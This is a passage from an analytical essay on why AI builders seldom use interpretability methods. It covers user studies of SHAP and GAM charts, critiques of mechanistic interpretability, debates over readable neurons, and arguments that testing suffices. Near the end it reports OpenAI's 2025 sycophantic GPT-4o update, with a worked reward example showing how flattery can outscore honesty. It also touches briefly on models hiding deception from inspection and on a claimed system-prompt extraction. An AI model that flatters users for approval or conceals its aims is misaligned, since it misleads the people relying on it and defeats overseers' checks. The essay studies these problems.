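*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison. The researchers divided 119 people with machine-learning experience into five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same income data. One question was which change to a person's details would switch the model's prediction from low income to high. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

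One group had an ordinary programming notebook with no ready-made explanations. Two groups had charts from a GAM or from SHAP. The other two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google, which let people explore the data and try out changes.

| What the group had | Average time on the questions | Correct answers | Effort, from 1 to 7 | Hints used, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 minutes | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
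| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People with an interpretability tool spent about a fifth as long on the questions and were 17 percentage points less accurate (given as "17%" in the paper's summary). With only five questions, that means they got about two right instead of about three.

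The tool users scored only slightly above chance. Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers counted two as correct, so a person choosing at random would score 40% on average. The groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The charts may have misled participants, or many participants may have hardly tried. They received a $25 gift card for finishing, and would have had more reason to be careful in real work.

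People in the comparison group could write code to produce their own explanations, and some used software for explaining individual predictions that a hint had linked to. So the experiment compares ready-made charts with explanations that people had to work for. The researchers had included such hints because they feared that people in this group would find the task too hard and give up. If some did give up, those who finished may have been unusually persistent, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The results are a reason to be careful about giving people finished charts, but they do not show that teams would be better off without interpretability.

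### Why a plausible answer can end the search

Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of their time, attention and information. People usually satisfice, stopping at the first option that seems good enough. Someone ordering dinner through an app, for example, might pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu. This usually works well, but it can go wrong when people use an unreliable shortcut to judge whether an option is good.

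The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and a data scientist wants to know what would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 would do so, but changing the age to 70 would not be enough because the passenger was travelling first class. Older passengers were less likely to survive, so a data scientist who accepts the first plausible answer may choose age and never discover the mistake.

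A ready-made chart makes it easy to stop early because it offers something plausible straight away. People without one had to look for evidence, and more of them wrote their own code and read the documentation. The theory of satisficing fits the GAM and SHAP groups well, since they spent less time and effort and used fewer hints. It fits the interactive tools less well, because satisficing is supposed to save effort and the people using these tools saved only time. The researchers had expected the tools to make people spend longer and think more carefully, but people answered quickly, found the work tiring and did no better. One called Google's tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

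The two studies also had different results on experience. In the 2020 study, more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the manipulated charts. In the 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or interpretability did not seem to make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. Sceptical and less confident participants tended to do better, but this finding is less certain than the main results because it came from an exploratory analysis.

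People can satisfice without believing that a model has been explained. An engineer with a deadline may know that a SHAP chart is incomplete and use it anyway, in which case the real obstacle is lack of time. But there is some evidence of a mistaken belief. The tool users were more confident in their answers than the people without ready-made explanations, even though fewer of their answers were right. They seem to have thought they understood the model better than they did.

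Both studies gave explanation tools to people who had agreed to take part, so they cannot show why other builders never install one. Teams that have never used a tool such as SHAP cannot have trusted its charts too much. When Bhatt and colleagues interviewed data scientists whose teams had no explainability tools, the interviewees thought such tools would help them, which suggests they did not think their models were already explained. Over-trust is a better explanation of why some users stop examining their models too soon, such as the survey respondents who never checked their explanations, than of why many builders never use explanation tools.

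### Leaving the problem to specialists

Builders could also assume that specialists elsewhere are taking care of interpretability. This is a weaker belief than thinking the problem is solved, because a builder can accept everything Amodei says about how little anyone understands AI models and still suppose that Anthropic's researchers will deal with it. This division of labour is familiar from web development, where most developers do not study how a processor works.

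Builders who think models can already be explained have some evidence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team that tries to find out what its AI is doing, and that Google DeepMind has released a large set of tools for looking inside models. But the same column quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's methods for keeping models safe. He wrote in September 2026 that checking models for hidden problems was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability.

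There is no direct evidence of how many builders think this way. Researchers have asked builders which tools they use and what gives them trouble, but do not seem to have asked whom they expect to understand their models. The nearest evidence is from participants in the 2020 study who trusted SHAP because it was public and popular. One said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed "they were showing SHAP values for a reason". These participants trusted that strangers had checked the tool, which is similar to trusting strangers to understand the model, but they were still using an explanation method themselves.

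Even if specialists came to understand a frontier model, a builder who relied on them would still have to investigate mistakes in its own product. A team at Google DeepMind can study how Gemini represents debt or detects a request for help with a cyberattack, but it does not see the policy documents a bank's chatbot retrieves or the prompt the bank's engineers wrote. If the chatbot gave a customer the wrong answer, the bank would have to find out why.

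## The explanation that builders think it cannot be done

The bank's engineers might never look for the cause. If they believe nobody can explain how a language model produces its answers, it makes sense for them to reword the prompt, test the chatbot again and move on.

People who say interpretability "cannot be done" may mean different things. Some may mean that nobody will ever be able to describe all the computation that matters in a large model. Others may mean that nobody can offer guarantees, such as a proof that a model will never deceive its users. Still others may mean that nobody can learn enough about a model even to fix a fault or catch a problem they would otherwise miss. Only the last belief is a reason to ignore interpretability altogether, because partial understanding can be useful without full understanding or guarantees. A doctor cannot describe every reaction in a patient's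 liver or guarantee that the patient will stay well, but a blood test is still worth doing.

### The compression argument

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that modern models are too large to be captured in an explanation a person can grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. The explanation would have to be short, perhaps a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte, or less than a billionth of the size of the weights. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller to do the same job.

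Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in a 2018 interview, which the essay quotes. He said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contained a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that describing only a model's main behaviors often leaves out the dangerous ones, because much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases that no simple rule covers. "It brakes for people in the road" might describe a driving system correctly on almost every street, but it would not help anyone predict what the car will do when a person crosses carrying a large mirror.

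Simplified versions of language models do predict text much less well than the originals. Researchers can replace the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reproduction of them, then run the rest of the model as usual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that the drop in performance is hard to convert accurately into computing power, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

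The compression argument is convincing against a short explanation of an entire model, but much weaker against an explanation of one answer. Amodei's example is asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". This explanation fits in a sentence because it leaves out everything the model would do with other questions. A builder investigating a customer's complaint usually needs to explain only one answer. However, when Amodei wrote this in 2025, researchers had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

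An explanation also doesn't have to fit in anyone's head. Engineers don't remember every line of a large program, but they can look up the part that has gone wrong because programmers divided the code into parts with separate jobs. Nobody divided up a neural network this way, so the compression argument depends on whether training produces readable parts anyway, which we can't tell from the size of the file.

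### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Another argument is that builders have to choose between a model that people can understand and one that works well. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued that complex, opaque models were far more powerful than neat statistical formulas. If so, a lender that insists on a readable model will turn away good customers and accept bad ones.

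Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her case is strongest for tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or income. She wrote that complicated and simple models often differ little in accuracy once a team has prepared such data carefully.

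One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules that was about as accurate on records from one Florida county. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could check this prediction in seconds. But COMPAS was right only about two-thirds of the time on those records, so matching it is less impressive than matching the best possible model.

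Rudin also had a general reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and the more there are, the more likely at least one is simple. Breiman had described this abundance of good models in the same 2001 paper.

The argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples from training, but nobody has built a good chatbot whose steps a person could follow. Chatbot builders therefore face a real trade-off when choosing which model to build, but that is no reason to think that studying a complicated model after training is hopeless. A team that cannot use a simple model arguably has more need of other ways to investigate the one it has. Teams predicting loan defaults have less excuse, since they can train a simple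 model and measure how much accuracy they lose, if any.

### A decade of disappointing results

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue, more practically, that researchers have tried to reverse-engineer neural networks for over a decade with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a model's decision. But when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, which should have ruined the explanation, one kind of map barely changed. Another team thought it had found the kind of sentence that one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but on a different set of texts the neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

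Larger models brought other problems. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its own disappointing results with them.

Weak findings can look strong when researchers test many things at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the researchers had not corrected for the number of points they tested, the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. If a scan covers 10,000 points and each has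 a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten points will seem active by chance.

Méloux and colleagues point out that feature attribution, probes, SAEs and even some methods that intervene on a model can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and test it against alternatives, not to give up. A builder could do a simple version of this test by running the same method on a randomised copy of the model. If the explanation of the copy looks just as good, the original explanation is probably worthless.

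Nanda had spent years on the most ambitious interpretability research, so his loss of faith in it carries more weight than an outsider's criticism. He discussed it in July 2025 on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The episode summary by the host, Wiblin, describes the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability as "probably dead". Nanda himself said more mildly that his hope of understanding everything important happening inside a model "just hasn't worked out very well". He had once seen a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal, and he now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He asked listeners not to conclude that anyone should abandon the field or cut investment heavily.

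Nanda gave Wiblin an example of an impressive result that turned out to show less than it first seemed to. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have changed one stored fact. Later work found that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. The edit could have added a much stronger new fact that overrode the old one without removing it. The researchers had still learned something about how the model stores facts.

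Nanda does not expect interpretability to provide guarantees. As Wiblin put it, even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability might demonstrate that a model has bad aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda also doubts that any other method can give a guarantee, which he compares to promising that a particular human will never betray you. A builder who rejects interpretability because it cannot give guarantees should reject ordinary testing for the same reason.

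Testing is especially likely to miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in every ten million requests, a company that tries a million requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to estimate the probability of such failures from the model's internal workings, without observing one. This might partly answer the compression argument, because a computer could use an account of the model that no person could read. The plan would produce an estimate, not a guarantee, and Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline" that still lacks some ingredients.

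Useful partial understanding has a better record. One of Nanda's favourite examples is a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Researchers found positions that AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters could not, and used them to teach the grandmasters a concept the program had developed. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, felt they had learned something new. Nanda warned that this was the only example he knew of anyone extracting superhuman knowledge from a model, and that chess was probably easier than most subjects. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept partial understanding. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and say they have used it to make models more honest. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals.

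Amodei was far more hopeful in 2025. He recalled that for decades most people had believed nobody could understand these models, and he thought recent progress had overturned that view. He would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

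Amodei's evidence leaves room for doubt. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% of them at most. Amodei was extrapolating from a fast start, and he runs a company that hopes to gain a commercial advantage from explaining its models' decisions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said that checking Anthropic's models for hidden problems was getting "really hard", which also suggests that the 2027 goal is not close.

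Even if Amodei is right, a scan that finds most problems would fall well short of a guarantee. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an MRI scan of a brain shows which areas are involved in a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. What Amodei promised by 2035 is closer to what Nanda still hopes for than the phrases "MRI for AI" and "probably dead" suggest.

### The dispute over readable neurons

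The strongest recent challenge to the pessimists is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a former pessimist. He argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and would benefit if he were right.

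Researchers had long pointed to a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as apparent evidence that networks combine unrelated things when they lack the capacity to represent them separately. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the same image model with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help models learn better, so the result counts against the view that better performance always makes a model harder to understand.

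For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each direction, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

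In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the rise to 90% does not mean that models have become 50 times more readable. The newer figure also depends on how many weak activations the researchers count and what they consider one job. Cammarata warns readers not to rely on it too heavily.

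His colleagues provided more systematic tests in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which is often easy to rule out. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also concede that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

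Researchers outside Goodfire found some of the same things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts was active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. In both cases it was adding "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

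Other researchers were less impressed with Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

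Scale is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got bigger, which seems to support Goodfire. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so someone following the whole computation would have far more to read, even if every neuron had a clear label. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' private designs.

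If Goodfire's results hold up, neural networks do have readable parts, which would greatly weaken the compression argument. Researchers would still have to work out how thousands of parts combine to produce an answer, but readable neurons could be useful before then. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

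The table shows how strongly each argument counts against each kind of understanding.

| Argument | Against full understanding | Against guarantees | Against useful partial understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short explanation cannot capture a huge model | Strong, unless the model has readable parts | Moderate, because rare cases get left out | Weak, because one answer may have a short explanation |
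| Accurate models have to be complicated | Moderate for chatbots, weak for much tabular data | Weak | Very weak, because people can study a model after training |
| Research has a poor record | Moderate | Moderate | Weak to moderate, because some methods have worked |
| Deception could be in the part nobody understands | None | Strong | Weak, because finding some problems is still useful |

Only the poor record gives a builder much reason to doubt that interpretability can be useful, and new results could change that record.

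### Whether builders hold this view

Survey evidence on this point is old and indirect. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% of those who answered thought this more likely than not.

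This shows that most AI researchers were pessimistic about the next five years, but not that they thought explanation was impossible. The question was also about users, so a respondent might have expected researchers to find the reasons and companies to keep them private, much as OpenAI and Anthropic now withhold their models' raw reasoning. People who publish at academic conferences may also think differently from engineers who build products.

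Interviews with builders show little sign that they think interpretability is impossible. The data scientists and engineers who spoke to Hong and colleagues and to Bhatt and colleagues wanted help explaining their models, and people seldom ask for tools to do something they consider impossible. The product builder who refused to let one language model grade another because it was a "black box" came closer to this view, but may have had no opinion on whether researchers could ever explain such a model. The sceptics in the survey by Mosbach and colleagues mostly complained instead that interpretability was unnecessary.

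At least one prominent builder, Sam Altman, seems to think the problem may be solvable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI could have wanted Goodfire for its staff or customers, but Altman's interest in this research would be odd if he thought it had no chance of working.

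Nanda came closer to holding the belief himself. He told Wiblin that he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, and found this depressing but plausible. He changed his mind after seeing research by Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, that found curve-detecting neurons in image models. Someone who thinks models cannot be explained might be expected to react this way to a method that works. But Nanda went on to lead an interpretability team, and engineers who were unmoved by the same research are much less likely to be interviewed about it.

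Nanda also suggested why so many engineers never consider the question. Most progress in machine learning over the past decade came from giving flexible algorithms enormous amounts of data and computing power, and he thinks this taught people to judge a model by its output without thinking about how the model produces it. An engineer who learned the job this way may call a model a black box simply because everyone else does.

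## The explanation that builders do not need it

Judging a model by its output may also be sensible. The shopping company whose model began recommending blurry pictures responded by tightening its tests. If testing and adjusting a model fixes most faults, builders can reasonably spend their time on that instead of on interpretability.

Christopher Potts of Stanford often hears versions of this view from colleagues. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, he lists six doubts about the field and answers each. Interpretability is one of his favourite research areas, which makes his concessions to the sceptics somewhat more credible.

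### Machines that worked before anyone could explain them

One doubt about interpretability is that "analysis is overrated". People who think this see AI as a branch of engineering, in which results matter more than understanding. The more moderate among them say only that, this early in the field, trying things out takes less effort than developing a theory.

Researchers argued about this publicly in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for earlier work, told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi wanted the systems that govern health care and influence elections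 to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first had done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, because nobody could prove that training them would reliably succeed. LeCun compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

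The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Rahimi and his co-author, Benjamin Recht, explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they wanted better experiments more than mathematics, and did not want invention to slow down. They admired batch normalisation, a popular training technique, because it "works amazingly well in practice", even though they did not understand it.

One of the puzzles in their talk also turned out to be an ordinary software bug. Training had stopped working after someone changed how a program rounded numbers. A colleague found that the new rounding turned one of the training algorithm's settings from 0.999 into 1. The algorithm divides by a number that depends on one minus this setting, so it was now dividing by zero. Finding the bug did not require anyone to understand what the network had learned.

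Rahimi and LeCun were mostly arguing about why training methods work rather than about interpretability, but LeCun's historical argument applies to both. James Watt improved the steam engine without a theory of thermodynamics, and by the same reasoning a builder can presumably release a chatbot without a theory of how its neurons work.

Potts replies that building AI without scientific theories would be like structural engineering without models of wind shear. His claim that deep causal theories "always" lead to new techniques and products is too strong. His more modest point is that someone who thinks it is too early to invest in understanding should still hope that somebody else is doing it. This is a good reason to fund interpretability research, but it gives an individual builder no reason to take part, just as Watt's customers could leave thermodynamics to the physicists.

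Rahimi thought the answer depended on what people were building. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*.

### Whether testing is enough

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, argued for testing outputs in a speech in Sydney in June 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his example of a bank that refuses someone a loan and blames a lack of collateral. The applicant cannot tell from this explanation whether the real reason was their skin colour, but comparing many decisions can reveal discrimination. If the bank accepts 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants with similar finances, it has a problem whatever reasons it gives. Norvig added that people are no better at explaining their decisions, since psychologists have found that people often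 decide first and make up a reason afterwards.

David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team behind the quiz-playing computer Watson, disagreed. He told Axios in *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) that he needed an explanation so he could criticise it. Someone has to answer for a decision based on a computer's advice, and Ferrucci did not want to risk relying on advice he could not examine. Norvig's method also needs a large number of decisions, so it does not help a doctor with one unusual patient.

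At NIPS that December, LeCun argued in a debate that machine learning does not need interpretability, because testing is what matters in the end. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The other speakers included Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, took the opposite side and gave an example that posed a problem for LeCun's argument.

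In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a more readable model trained on the same records contained a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors gave pneumonia patients with asthma such intensive care that they survived more often than other patients. Acting on the rule would have been dangerous, and the neural network had probably learned it too. Caruana discusses the project in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017).

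Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with intensive care, and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk will do well on any test that uses the hospital's records, because those patients received intensive care. If the hospital then sends such patients home because the model rates their risk as low, four times as many will die. Adding more of the hospital's records to the test would only make the researchers more confident in the model.

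LeCun could answer that this was a bad test. Drug companies test a medicine in staged trials, which they stop if too many patients come to harm, rather than by looking through old records. A trial of the pneumonia model would have exposed the fault, though some patients might have died. Few builders run trials like this. A builder could also have found the fault with a black-box method, by changing "asthma" from yes to no and seeing the predicted risk go up, but only if someone had thought to try asthma. With a readable model, a doctor can notice the strange rule without having suspected it.

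The debate settled little. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind who was in the audience, called it "somewhat sloppy but entertaining" in *Deep Safety* (2018). She thought people want interpretability partly because AI systems make mistakes, and would need it less if the systems were perfectly reliable. In a paper for the same symposium, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that interpretability researchers "fail to ask what end the proposed interpretability serves", and builders have little reason to learn a method if they cannot see its purpose.

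### The bitter lesson

Many builders have learned from experience to distrust human insight. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computing power win in the end, "and by a large margin". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to build in human knowledge of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

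An engineer could reasonably apply this to interpretability. Someone who spends six months working out why a model makes mistakes in long division may find that the next model, trained with more computing power, rarely makes them.

Sutton, however, objected to people building their own ideas about thinking into AI systems. He did not discuss whether they should study a system after training it. He called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", but that is closer to the compression argument than to a claim that nobody needs to understand them.

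Potts argues that lessons from studying a model can lead to a general method that scales better. His example is how transformers, the networks behind most language models, keep track of word order. A transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together, so it needs a way to represent each one's position. Early designs often used absolute encodings, in which every position had its own list of numbers. If a model was trained only on passages of up to 2,000 tokens, its training didn't cover position 5,000.

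Newer schemes put more weight on the distance between tokens. One popular scheme rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position. In a simplified version with 10 degrees per position, the tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, so they are 20 degrees apart. The tokens at positions 5,003 and 5,005 are also 20 degrees apart, so the network can treat the two pairs the same way.

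Potts says that such schemes helped make very long inputs possible, and that enlarging models with absolute encodings would not have been enough. The improvement fits well with Sutton's lesson, because nobody had to build in any knowledge of grammar. But Potts credits it to interpretability only "in a broad sense", and a researcher could have come up with the rotation from the mathematics, without examining a trained model.

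### Improvements that came from analysis

Some people also doubt that interpretability has contributed much to AI's recent progress. Potts thinks this is unfair and gives several examples, three of which are in the table.

| Improvement | What researchers found | What they or others changed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading image classifier from 2013 | The first layer of an earlier network picked up very fine and very coarse detail, but little in between | Gave the first layer smaller filters, placed closer together |
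| Newer state space models, an alternative to transformers | Transformers have "induction heads", which find an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it | Designed state space models that are better at this kind of recall |
| Vision transformers with "register" tokens | Large models used patches of plain background to store information about the whole picture | Added blank tokens to hold this information |

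These are examples of interpretability because researchers looked inside a trained network and used what they found, but looking inside mattered more in some cases than in others. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who built the 2013 classifier, might have arrived at smaller filters just by trying several sizes. Trial and error seems less likely to have led anyone to add blank tokens to a picture.

Potts goes further and says that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that this is "still interpretability work" even when researchers do it informally and rely partly on intuition. This is about as broad as the definition that the Redwood Research researcher considered. It makes the claim that interpretability improves models true almost by definition, so the claim does not help a builder decide whether to learn to train a sparse autoencoder.

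The narrower examples are better evidence, but they come from researchers designing new networks. None of them involves a company using interpretability to fix a product. Builders who use a closed model through an API could not have made any of these changes. Potts seems to recognise the problem, since he advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

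The doubt Potts finds hardest to answer is that interpretability is not making AI safer. He gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. He says people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations.

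OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is consistent with much of this and does not mention interpretability. OpenAI responded to a faulty model update much as a company does when an ordinary software release goes wrong. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and they changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote (2025) that the account reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

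Testing worked less well than Potts's summary implies. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had shown good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many of them could have encountered the fault before OpenAI removed it.

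OpenAI was also less sure of the cause than Potts suggests. Its "early assessment" was that several training changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

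A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins:

Honest: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.80

Flattering: (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.74

If feedback counts for 40%, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training now encourages flattery. Someone who knew the rewards could work this out without looking at the model's activations.

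Confirming the explanation is harder. In 2018, Rahimi and his colleagues recommended removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter. OpenAI had tested many of its changes separately, but this kind of test can miss a fault that appears only when changes are combined. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and OpenAI could hardly train a model for each. OpenAI attributed the flattery to training, but Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery.

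OpenAI did not need to know who was right, because it could go back to a version that people had already used for some time. A week after the release, it was still trying to "fully understand what went wrong". This is good evidence that a builder can repair a model without understanding the fault. But going back works only if an earlier version is free of the fault and still good enough to use.

The episode is weaker evidence that interpretability would have been useless. Nobody has shown that a white-box method would have caught the problem before the release, but OpenAI has not said that it tried one. Adding a test for sycophancy to its release checks was an easier remedy. An engineer choosing between writing that test and starting an interpretability project would sensibly write the test first.

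### Models that can recognise a test

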